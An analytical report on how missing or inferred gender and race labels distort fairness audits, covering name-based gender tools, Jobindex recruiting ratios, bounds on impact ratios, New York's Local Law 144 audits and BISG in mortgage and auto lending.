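The most accurate gender tool mislabelled 4.4% of people, and Genderize.io, the most popular, mislabelled 4.6%. Error rates varied widely between groups. Genderize.io mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, or roughly 6.5% of women and 2% of men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It mislabelled all 139 non-binary respondents because it has only two labels. It also mislabelled 57% of transgender respondents, but 92% of those errors involved people who were also non-binary.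 Its error rate for transgender men was 8%. When Lockhart and colleagues accepted only labels with at least 99% confidence, large differences between groups remained.

In a group with equal numbers of Chinese women and men, the tool would label 57 of every 100 women and 13 of every 100 men as women. About 81% of the people labelled women and 67% of those labelled men would therefore be labelled correctly. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the attenuation formula gives a measured gap that is 48% of the true gap, even before the auditor assigns any genders at random. For the survey's women and men as a whole, the measured gap is about 93% of the true gap. An auditor who compared countries could therefore mistake poor labels in China for greater equality there.

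The tool's errors fall mostly on women in some groups but not in others, so a single correction for women would not fix them. Women made up 88% of the mislabelled Vietnamese respondents and 76% of the Chinese, but only 46% of the Japanese.

Like the survey, Kwiek's manual check suggests that women are more likely than men to be mislabelled, although its raw counts seem to show the opposite. Of 130 scientists whom Genderize.io labelled as women, 28 were men, while only 3 of 129 labelled as men were women. But the check covered almost equal numbers of labelled women and labelled men, and in the full data labelled men are nearly four times as numerous. Among the checked cases that met the 0.90 cut-off, about 17% of labelled women were men and 2% of labelled men were women. If those shares held in the full data, the tool would have mislabelled about 8% of women and 4% of men. The true rates are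 probably lower, because the check deliberately included more names from places where the tool does badly.

Race tools did worse than gender tools. Their accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. The best tool, predictrace, mislabelled fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars. Error rates also varied with parents' education, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, though the paper's introduction and results are inconsistent about which group's rate rose with education. A correction that assumes one error rate for each race would therefore still distort a comparison by social class.

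### Seventeen names from Stack Overflow

Scientists mostly publish under their own names, but users of online forums can call themselves anything. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) studied a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The site does not record gender, so the researchers inferred it with genderComputer, a tool that relies on names and countries. About a million users who had answered questions gave both a name and a location. The tool assigned a gender to 622,995 of them, labelling 11% of that group as women, and the researchers discarded the users it could not label.

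To check genderComputer, researchers showed 440 usernames to paid online workers, who could answer "male", "female" or "neither". The workers settled on a gender for 17 names that genderComputer could not classify, labelling 14 as male and 3 as female.

A fair coin would have labelled eight or nine of the 17 names female on average, and three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Its labels would have matched the workers' for about half the names on average, whereas labelling everyone male would have matched for about 14. On average, the workers thought about 82% of the names that the coin would have labelled female were male.

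The workers' answers may not match the users' actual genders, however. Amendola and colleagues note that people tend to assume an unclear username belongs to a man, and that some women choose male-sounding names to avoid bias. Seventeen names are also too few to show that unplaced users differ from the rest of the site. If 11% of unplaced users were women, as among labelled users, a sample of 17 would still include three or more women over a quarter of the time.

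Assigning gender by a fair coin is especially damaging on this site because most of its users are men. About 377,000 users had no label. If 11% of them are women, the coin would add about 188,500 people to the 68,000 labelled women, and only about 35% of that combined group would be women. If unlabelled users resemble labelled users of the same gender, the measured gap would be about a third of the true one. Among users who had answered questions since 2017, labelled men had an average reputation score of 1,529 and labelled women 973. If the same share of these users had no label, the coin would cut the 556-point difference to about 180.

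### How a measurement gap becomes an unequal benefit

Someone whose name has no gender label can lose an opportunity when people act on the measurement. Wang and colleagues list recruiting software that lets employers search for women, directories of women experts for journalists, and tools that audit hiring by inferring gender from first names. If a search filter relies on names, a woman whose name it cannot classify does not appear in the results.

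Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in citation diversity statements, short sections in which authors report the estimated gender make-up of the people they cite. Authors usually estimate this with a program that looks up first names. The researchers found 239 papers published between 2020 and 2024 with such statements. They matched 216 of these to 432 papers that had no statement but came from the same journals and had similar fields, team sizes, regions and first authors' genders. Women's names made up 30.8% of the cited names in papers with statements and 23.8% in the others.

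After adjusting for differences between the papers, Wang and colleagues estimated that the share of women's names was 7.1 points higher in papers with statements. The share of men's names was 1.1 points higher, which could be due to chance. The share of gender-blind names, meaning unlisted or androgynous ones, was 8.6 points lower. The share of English names was 6.1 points higher, while the shares of Chinese, Japanese and Arab names were 3.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points lower. Papers with statements therefore had a higher share of women's names and a lower share of names that the tool could not classify, with no drop in the share of men's names.

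An invented reference list shows how the reporting rule could encourage this. It contains 100 cited authors, of whom the tool labels 24 as women and 50 as men and leaves 26 unlabelled. The writer replaces one of the labelled men with someone else, and the reported share of women changes as follows:

| Reporting rule | New author is a woman with a listed name | New author is a woman with an unlisted name | New author is a man with an unlisted name |
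|---|---|---|---|
| Drop unlabelled people | +1.4 points | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Report them as a separate group | +1.0 point | no change | no change |
| Assign gender by fair coin (average) | +1.0 point | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |

Under all three rules, the writer gains most by citing a woman with a listed name, and citing an unlisted woman counts no more than citing an unlisted man. When a coin flip assigns gender, citing either one earns, on average, half the credit of citing a listed woman.

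The citation data cannot show that the statements caused the difference, because authors who write them may already read and cite more work from English-speaking countries. How clearly names signal gender also does not explain some of the figures. Italian names are among the easiest for gender-guesser to classify, yet their share was 0.6 points lower in papers with statements (a result on the edge of statistical significance). The share of Hispanic names, which also tend to signal gender clearly, was 1.0 point lower. It is also unknown how many of the missing gender-blind names belonged to women, because the tool could not determine their gender.

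Two experiments provide better evidence of cause. In the first, 750 Americans each chose six scholars for a real Facebook advertisement from a list of 24 men and 6 women from Britain, Italy, Germany, China, South Korea and Thailand. Each profile showed the scholar's first name (in Latin letters), field, research interests, title and the university that awarded their latest degree. Wang and colleagues then told a random half of the participants what percentage of their choices were women, gave the other half only unrelated feedback, and asked everyone to choose a seventh scholar.

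The feedback raised the share of participants who chose a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who chose an Eastern woman rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, which could be chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

The second experiment tested whether participants were simply unfamiliar with Eastern names. Participants came from China, South Korea, Italy and Germany, and 1,443 finished the task. Each list contained one woman and five men from each of those countries. Feedback again raised Western women's share of final choices, from 7.8% to 21.4%, but had no clear effect on the share for Eastern women. Even among Chinese and South Korean participants, the share choosing an Eastern woman rose only from 8.1% to 9.0%, while the share choosing a Western woman rose from 7.8% to 17.7%.

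These results fit the legibility explanation well. Without feedback, participants chose Eastern women about as often as Western women, so a general dislike of Eastern scholars is an unlikely cause. Familiarity with Chinese culture would not help a reader much if the Latin spelling has already removed the clue to gender. However, neither experiment included a condition that stated each scholar's gender. If feedback helped Eastern and Western women equally in such a condition, that would show that names that did not reveal gender were the cause.

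### When name origin looks like gender

Dropping people whose names can't be assigned a gender can also make it unclear what a gender gap measures. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models about 4,685 people, tools and other named things. Their score, NameRank, is the share of models that can state a specific true fact not given in the question. They used gender-guesser to sort computer science faculty into 252 people with men's names and 77 with women's names. The men scored 0.085 higher (p = 0.004), meaning about three more of the 36 models recognised the average man than the average woman. In two smaller groups of researchers, the gaps were 0.025 and 0.055, and neither was statistically significant.

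Gender-guesser could not label most Chinese and Korean first names, so Li and Shi dropped those people. In earlier work, Li found that models recognise researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as others. The sample therefore leaves out many of the people whom models are least likely to recognise, and the 0.085 figure applies mainly to faculty with Western names.

Even within the sample, some of the gap could come from name origin. Suppose models recognise faculty with Western names at a rate of 0.60 and those with East Asian names at 0.30, regardless of gender. If 5% of the labelled men and 20% of the labelled women have East Asian names, the men will average 0.585 and the women 0.540, a gap of 0.045 due entirely to name origin. Li and Shi describe the gender gap as partly entangled with name origin, and say that separating the two would require accurate gender labels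 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean names.

Assigning gender to the dropped faculty by a fair coin toss would not separate the effect of gender from that of name origin. Men outnumber women by more than three to one among the labelled faculty. If the dropped group has a similar mix, the coin toss would lower the women's average because of name origin, as in Kwiek's data. Comparing women and men within each name origin avoids that problem, but it requires enough labelled people of each origin, and gender-guesser labels only about one in ten scientists with Chinese names.

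### Whether to infer gender from names at all

Some researchers object to inferring gender from names, whatever the error rate. Lockhart and colleagues' first of five recommendations is what they call critical refusal, the principle that sometimes nobody should build or use such a tool. They point out that researchers seldom infer sexuality, disability or class from names, however useful the information might be. They also quote Mihaljević and colleagues, who concluded that studies of publications can include all genders only if they stop using names and photographs as proxies for gender.

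Inferring someone's gender overrides that person's own account of it. This matters most for people who publish under initials or choose an androgynous name so that readers cannot tell their gender. Tools with only two gender labels also exclude non-binary people by design and may reinforce the belief that anyone can read gender at a glance. Lockhart and colleagues also cite research in which people judged misgendering by an algorithm to be more harmful than misgendering by a person.

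Dong and Wang (2026) reply to this objection by separating legitimacy (whether anyone should make the inference) from validity (whether the inference measures what the study claims to measure). An argument about one does not settle the other, because an accurate tool can be an unacceptable way to treat people, and a study with an acceptable purpose can rely on useless labels.

The validity of inferring gender from names depends on whether an audit studies identity or perception. To test whether women receive fewer loans, auditors need to know which applicants are women. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based inference for studying perception, such as whether readers favour names that look male. Amendola and colleagues defend their method on these grounds, because they wanted to know whether people who ask questions on Stack Overflow prefer answers from users they take to be men.

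Assigning gender by a fair coin flip labels people without asking them, including those who chose a name to prevent it. Even if the labels serve only to produce a total, they are unnecessary, because counting each unlabelled person as half a woman and half a man gives nearly the same average without putting anyone in a group. The labels also carry no information about a person's identity, and they are no better as a measure of perception. If readers cannot tell whether Wei is a man or a woman, "unknown" is the correct record of what they perceive, so recording a random gender instead is an error.

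Abstention is easier to defend as a way of treating people, since it assigns no gender to those who chose not to signal one. It can also be fully valid in an audit of perception, because people with unreadable names form a real third group whose results the auditor can report. In an audit of identity, the same people count as missing data, and Kwiek's figures show how differently they can fare. Lockhart and colleagues suggest that tools report unlisted names separately from ambiguous ones.

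Declining to guess a person's gender also has a drawback for the people left out. A Chinese woman whose name no tool can classify avoids a wrong label, but she also goes uncounted when a university or employer measures how many women it has. Asking people directly would respect their own accounts and include those who are neither women nor men, but it would still leave gaps in the data, since 86% of the authors whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed did not take the survey.

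## Hiring tools: leaving people unlabelled and reporting bounds

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in September 2021 because it did not want recruiters to take gender into account (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). It also stopped asking for age, and it removed names and photos from the search results that recruiters see.

The gender field reads "Not provided" for everyone who has registered since then, and for earlier users who declined to choose between "Male" and "Female". The missing data made it harder to find out whether recruiters were treating women and men equally. Jobindex could have kept asking for gender and hidden it from recruiters by storing the answers where only an auditor could read them.

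### A reference list that worked better in testing than in use

Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers built their own reference list from about 600,000 pairs of first names and self-reported genders. They gave each person without a recorded gender the most common label for their first name. If the name was not on the list or the name field was blank, they left the person unlabelled. They also tried requiring a minimum share of one gender before assigning a label, but this made no difference to performance.

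To test the method, the researchers split the people with known genders into ten parts, hid the genders in one part at a time and predicted them from the other nine. The program labelled 94.5% of people and left 5.5% unlabelled. Roughly one label in 130 was wrong, and the F1 score for the labelled people was 99.25 out of 100. F1 combines the share of labels that are right with the share of each group's members that the program finds.

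The program left a much larger share of people unlabelled in the CV database than in the test. Job seekers had reported their own gender on 41.1% of CVs, and the program inferred it for another 36.2%, leaving 22.6% unknown. The program therefore gave no label for about 38% of the 58.8% of CVs without a self-reported gender, seven times the rate in the test. At the test's rate, only about 3% of all CVs would have stayed unknown.

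The likely reason is that the test used people who had answered the gender question, all of whom registered before September 2021, while the program was meant to label people who registered later or had declined to answer. Newer job seekers may have names that are missing from the list, and someone who withholds a gender may well withhold a first name too. Kaya and Bogers do not report how many of the unknown CVs had blank names and how many had unlisted ones, so it is unclear how much a longer list would help.

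The labels' 99.25% accuracy may not carry over either. Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that inferring gender from first names could misclassify people from some cultural backgrounds more often than others, and Jobindex does not record cultural background. Even if the accuracy did carry over, labelling people by name and tossing a coin for everyone else would have given the right gender for about 97% of people in the test but only about 80% of those whose gender was actually missing.

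Testing on people who chose to report their gender therefore shows how well a list works for people like them. An auditor could learn more by reporting coverage separately for people who registered after the gender question disappeared, which costs nothing, and by asking a random sample of them their gender.

### Recruiters and the recommender

Jobindex's recruiters search the database for people who might suit a vacancy and contact them about it. Since 2023, a recommender system has ranked CVs by how well they match the job advertisement and offered recruiters 100 candidates before they start their own search. Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters used the recommendations for 37,070 vacancies and skipped them for 21,695.

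For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men. This is an impact ratio with men as the comparison group. They then averaged the 27 months:

| How the candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
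| Recruiters who used the recommendations and also searched | 0.854 |

The figure for the recommender alone is hypothetical. It assumes that Jobindex automatically contacted the top-ranked candidates for each vacancy, in the same number that recruiters actually contacted. The ratio was lower for the full list of 100, at 0.642. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

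The candidates recruiters found by searching further after looking at the recommendations came closest to parity, with a ratio of 0.876. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the recommender alone, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. So the vacancies in the two groups may have differed in ways that affect the ratio. Kaya and Bogers also report a difference of 0.063 between combined and human-only recruiting, but their averages differ by 0.041.

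The ratios compare all women in the database with all men, whatever work they are looking for, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower them. The mix of vacancies doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within each of 87 job categories, men were over-represented among contacted candidates in 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, a category in which most of the CVs belong to women.

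### A check on people who reported their gender

Kaya and Bogers repeated the analysis using only CVs with self-reported gender. They found the same trends with slightly different ratios, though they do not give the new figures.

This is good evidence that wrong guesses did not create the pattern. If they had, the pattern should have weakened or disappeared once the guesses were removed. But the check does not cover the 22.6% of CVs without a label, because both analyses leave them out. It also excludes everyone who registered after September 2021, so it cannot show whether newer job seekers fare differently.

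By a rough calculation, the ratio of 0.854 for combined recruiting would fall below 0.8, changing the result, if recruiters contacted unlabelled women at less than about 62% of the men's rate. This assumes that half of the unlabelled people are women and that recruiters contacted unlabelled men as often as other men. A disparity that size would be much larger than the one among labelled people, but similar to the recommender's for its full list.

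The paper does not report how often recruiters contacted unlabelled people, which is the most useful number missing from it. Kaya and Bogers cite research on other recruitment platforms that found people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer messages. Jobindex hides names from recruiters, which should reduce any such effect, but a CV can still show where someone studied or worked.

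### What a coin would have done at Jobindex

Suppose Kaya and Bogers had instead assigned gender to the unlabelled 22.6% by a fair coin. Assume that women and men are equally numerous, and that having no label is unrelated to the chance of being selected. The coin would put 11.3% of each gender in the wrong group, so by the same mixing that produces the attenuation formula, a true ratio of ρ would become

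measured ratio = (0.887 × ρ + 0.113) / (0.887 + 0.113 × ρ)

The recommender's ratio would rise from 0.70 to about 0.76. The ratio for recruiters choosing from its recommendations would rise from 0.79 to about 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. Kaya and Bogers use that threshold only as an illustration, since it comes from American practice. The ratio for combined recruiting would rise from 0.85 to about 0.89.

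Women have 48% of the labelled CVs, so the assumption of equal numbers is nearly correct for that group. The assumption about outcomes is untested. Under both assumptions, leaving people unlabelled was the better choice here. But a reader who sees only "0.79" cannot tell how much the result depends on the people left out.

### Deriving bounds

Bounds show how much the unlabelled people could change the measured disparity. In an invented audit, a classifier selects 300 of 1,000 women, 400 of 1,000 men, and 70 of another 200 people who have no gender label. Dropping the unlabelled people gives a ratio of women's to men's selection rates of 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Assigning each of them a gender by a fair coin toss gives, on average, 335 selected out of 1,100 women and 435 out of 1,100 men, a ratio of 0.77.

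To find the lowest possible ratio, the auditor assigns the unlabelled people in the way that makes women's results look worst. Each rejected person who turns out to be a woman lowers the women's rate and raises the men's. Each selected person who turns out to be a man does the same. The worst case is therefore that all 130 rejected people are women and all 70 selected people are men:

- women's rate = 300 / (1,000 + 130) = 26.5%
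- men's rate = (400 + 70) / (1,000 + 70) = 43.9%
- lowest ratio = 0.60

Reversing the assignment gives the highest ratio. If the 70 selected people are all women and the 130 rejected people are all men, the women's rate is 370/1,070 (34.6%), the men's rate is 400/1,130 (35.4%), and the ratio is 0.98.

The general formulas use W and M for the numbers of labelled women and men, w and m for the numbers of each selected, and s and t for the unlabelled people selected and rejected:

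lowest ratio = [w / (W + t)] ÷ [(m + s) / (M + s)]

highest ratio = [(w + s) / (W + s)] ÷ [m / (M + t)]

The formulas assume that the existing labels are correct and that every person is either a woman or a man, but they assume nothing else about who the unlabelled people are. They describe only the people in the file, so an auditor who wants to generalise to future applicants also has to account for sampling error.

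In this example, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98, so the audit cannot show whether it is below 0.8. The audit does show that the classifier selected women at a lower rate than men, because even the highest possible ratio is below 1. At the same selection rates, about 45 unlabelled people (2% of the pool) would be enough to make it unclear whether the ratio is below 0.8, and about 220 (10%) would be enough to make it unclear whether women were selected at a lower rate.

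Bounds become almost useless when a tool selects very few people. For each Jobindex vacancy, recruiters contacted about 23 people from a database of over 180,000. If they contacted unlabelled people at the average rate, and each pairing of a CV with a vacancy is counted as a separate person, the bounds on the combined ratio of 0.854 would run from about 0.35 to 2.2. The range is this wide because, at each extreme, nearly all of the unlabelled people are in one group and all of the unlabelled people who were contacted are in the other. Someone contacted about several vacancies has the same gender each time, which would narrow the range somewhat.

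### Facts that narrow the bounds

An auditor may be able to rule out the extreme cases at the ends of the range. Suppose the employer has an anonymous count showing that 100 of the 200 unlabelled people in the invented audit are women. The ratio must then lie between 0.64 and 0.93. For it to reach 0.8, the classifier must have selected at least 43 of those 100 women and at most 27 of the 100 men, the reverse of the pattern among labelled people.

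Kallus, Mao and Zhou, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), study how much an auditor can learn by combining a dataset that records decisions but not group membership with another that does record group membership. The two datasets share some information, such as names or addresses. Their tools compute the narrowest bounds on a disparity that such data can support. Any narrower range, including the single figure that most audits publish, therefore depends on a further assumption.

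If the classifier selects 35 people from a set of 90 women and 10 men, at most 10 of those selected can be men, so between 25 and 35 are women. If the set instead contains 10 women and 90 men, between 0 and 10 of the 35 selected are women.

Suppose the 200 unlabelled people had applied for two occupations, 100 for each, and a professional register shows that 90% of the first set and 10% of the second are women. The classifier must then have selected between 25 and 45 of the 100 unlabelled women, which narrows the ratio considerably:

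| What the auditor knows about the 200 unlabelled people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier selected 70 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Also, 100 are women | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Also, the two occupations are 90% and 10% women | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Also, the two occupations are 95% and 5% women | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Only the last row is enough to decide whether the tool meets the 0.8 threshold. Information that predicts gender has to be very accurate to replace labels, although less accurate information still helps. It also has to describe the unlabelled people themselves. For example, a register showing that 95% of all nurses are women would mislead an auditor if the nurses with unlisted names had trained in countries where more nurses are men.

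An assumption about outcomes can also narrow the range. If 100 of the unlabelled people are women, and the auditor assumes that the classifier selected unlabelled women at a rate within 10 percentage points of the rate for labelled women, and likewise for men, the ratio lies between 0.71 and 0.79. Readers can accept or reject that assumption if the auditor states it and also publishes the wider range.

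Asking people is more reliable. Suppose the auditor contacts 100 of the 200 at random and learns that 50 are women, 15 of whom were selected, and 50 are men, 20 of whom were selected. The worst-case range shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.86. Because the auditor chose the 100 at random, their results can also help estimate how the other 100 fared, an estimate that worst-case bounds don't use.

### New York's unknown category

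New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to conduct annual bias audits of hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted a rule in 2023 to implement the law. Auditors must leave people of unknown sex or race out of the calculations and state how many there were. Employers must publish that number with the results. The agency added both requirements in the final version of the rule, after public comments on the second draft.

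The department's guidance bans inferred data, which rules out assigning gender at random as well as inferring it from name lists. An employer that lacks its own data can use records from other employers under certain conditions, or "test data", meaning any data that do not come from real use of the tool.

A system like the Jobindex recommender would not need an audit in New York. According to the same guidance, the law covers tools that assess people who have applied for a specific position, not tools that scan a bank of CVs or contact potential candidates.

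The ban on inference prevents employers from filling in missing labels with whichever method gives the best ratio. Assigning the labels at random would usually improve it. However, the rule requires too little information about the people left out. Auditors may leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but they must still publish its selection rate. For people of unknown category, who may outnumber every other group, they need to publish only a count.

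Leaving out that rate can change what a reader is able to conclude. In the invented audit, a reader who knew only that 200 people were unlabelled could place the ratio of women's selection rate to men's between 0.60 and 1.04, so the classifier might have favoured women. Knowing that the classifier selected 70 of the 200 lowers the upper bound to 0.98, which rules out that possibility.

The city's own example, with its ratio of 0.979, is more robust. It counts more than 2,500 people and leaves out 250 of unknown sex or race. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's stays between 0.81 and 1.18, whatever the sex of those 250 people and however many of them the tool selected. The example leaves out more people than necessary, because its comparison between women and men excludes applicants who stated their sex but not their race.

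For tools that score applicants, a reader may be able to work out the missing rate for people of unknown category. The rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the full sample. The city's second example has 168 people of known sex, 84 of whom score above the median, and 15 people of unknown category. The example does not make clear whether the auditor included those 15 when calculating the median. If so, and if there are no ties, 91 of the 183 people should score above it, so 7 of the 15 do.

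### Published audits with many unknown applicants

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Their team, from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

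One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues cite BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's Matching Model as examples. A ratio from such an audit is calculated only from the minority of applicants who disclosed their race or sex, so it would be the same even if the others had fared quite differently.

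To measure the effect of missing data, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group's selection rate. If x applicants have no label, the group's rate must lie between two extremes:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Gerchick and colleagues divided each end of the range by the rate of the most selected group. Most published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of them could have been below it. The 70% figure is a warning rather than an estimate, because the calculation assigns all the unlabelled applicants to each group in turn, and those assignments cannot all be true at once. When they instead assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as labelled ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. They considered this assumption unlikely to hold in practice.

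Their ranges keep the comparison group's rate fixed, so they are not strict bounds. For the invented audit, their formula gives 0.63 to 1.04, while letting both rates change gives 0.60 to 1.04. The difference is small in this case, and the simpler formula is easier to use when an audit covers seven racial groups.

Missing data matter much more for smaller groups, as the formula shows when applied to race in the city's example. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, for a published ratio of 0.84. With 250 people unknown, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. For the 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, it could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78, so readers can conclude almost nothing from the published 0.85. The same 250 people added little uncertainty to the comparison between women and men.

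Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, along with bounds that allow for the missing data. Neither requires guessing an applicant's group, so both are compatible with New York's ban on inference. The selection rates would take almost no extra work to calculate, because the employer already has every applicant's result.

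The city does allow audits to use test data instead, which can be worse than inferring demographics from names. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. An audit of random scores can't measure how a tool treats real people. An audit based on names would at least use the tool's real decisions, though it would still have all the problems of unlisted names and wrong labels.

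### Enforcement of the law

Until recently the city did little to check audits. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the enforcing agency, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga also said that the agency had not received many complaints and took an "education-first" approach (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Having few complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants often do not know that a tool assessed them.

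The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city agency had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. According to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from the company Bias Audit USA, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

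The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits. The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

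Stricter enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it would not by itself make them more informative about unlabelled applicants. An employer that does not know the race or sex of most of its applicants can comply with the reporting rule by publishing the number of applicants for whom this information is missing.

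## Mortgage decisions: dropping uncertain people or weighting them

American lenders often don't know an applicant's race because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars them from asking about race, national origin or sex. Chen and colleagues note that for car loans and credit cards, a lender may only invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, for use in compliance checks. The act also forbids these lenders to discriminate by race, so anyone checking for discrimination has to infer race from the loan file.

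Mortgages are an exception to the ban, and lenders report applicants' race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Researchers can therefore use mortgage records to test a method of inferring race. They hide the recorded race, apply the method, and compare the measured gap with the true one.

### From a surname and an address to a probability

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, inferred race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the calculation, which starts with a census table of surnames and adjusts the result for where the person lives:

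P(r | s, g) = p(r | s) × q(g | r) / Σ p(r′ | s) × q(g | r′)

Here p(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and q(g | r) is the share of all adults in group r who live in area g. The sum runs over six racial and ethnic groups, so the six probabilities add up to 1.

The agency's example is a person named Smith who lives in California. Nationally, 22.22% of Smiths are Black, and 6.03% of Black adults live in California. The product of these two figures is 0.0134. The products for all six groups add up to 0.0806, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 0.0134/0.0806, or 16.6%. The probability of being Hispanic rises from 1.6% to 5.4%, because nearly 28% of Hispanic adults live in California. In real cases the CFPB used the census block group, a far smaller area than a state, and it dropped applicants whose surnames were not in the census table.

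The formula assumes that people of the same race live in the same places whatever their surname. If Black people called Jones were more likely to live in a certain neighbourhood than both other Black people and other people called Jones, BISG would get their probabilities wrong.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Adding up the probabilities gave 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who had said they were Black. A likely reason is that the census describes the whole population, while Black adults are under-represented among mortgage applicants. The individual probabilities also tended to be too high. Of the 1,680 applicants to whom BISG gave a 50% to 60% chance of being Black, 44% had said they were.

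Some analysts turn these probabilities into hard labels with a cut-off, such as 80%. In the CFPB's sample, that cut-off labels 5,210 people as Black, 89% of whom had said they were. But it misses 61% of Black applicants, compared with 35% of Hispanic applicants, whose surnames are much more informative. The CFPB rejected cut-offs for this reason and used the probabilities themselves.

### The Ally case

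In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, one of the largest American auto lenders, to pay $98 million. Of that, $80 million was damages for borrowers and $18 million was a civil penalty, though Chen and colleagues call the whole sum a fine.

Ally financed cars through dealers. It set each borrower's interest rate according to risk, let the dealer charge more, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. The agencies concluded that dealers had added larger markups for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers than for similar White borrowers. They counted more than 235,000 people who had overpaid between April 2011 and December 2013, which makes the damages about $340 each. The agencies said they would identify these people from loan data. This is harder than estimating an average, because each payment has to go to a particular person, and a 53%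 chance that someone is Black is not enough to determine whether that person is owed money.

BISG supported the case, according to Chen and colleagues, and the method soon became controversial. A 2015 report from the House Committee on Financial Services had "junk science" in its title. Other researchers had tested BISG on loans where the borrower's race was known and found that it seemed to exaggerate disparities, though nobody had explained why. In 2018 Congress cancelled the CFPB's guidance on discrimination in auto lending but left the underlying act unchanged.

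### Federal policy since 2025

Federal regulators have since largely stopped acting on statistical disparities in lending. In *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities*, Paoletta (2025), then the CFPB's chief legal officer, told staff not to bring bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence" and limited enforcement to proven intentional discrimination with identified victims. BISG alone cannot meet that standard because it estimates a group's average and does not show a lender's intentions or any victim's race.

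A week after the memo, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to end liability for *disparate impact* as far as possible. A policy has a disparate impact when it affects one group worse than others without a legitimate business reason, even if no one intended that effect. CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, which covers 2024 but describes later changes, states that the agency will no longer use the concept and has closed the parts of open examinations and investigations that relied on it. The agency also terminated earlier orders that relied on it, according to a passage quoted in *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, an analysis by the law firm Hinshaw.

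CFPB then amended the regulation itself through *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July 2026 that covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Under the amended regulation, the act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The agency's page on the 2013 case, *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank*, now opens with a notice to that effect. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

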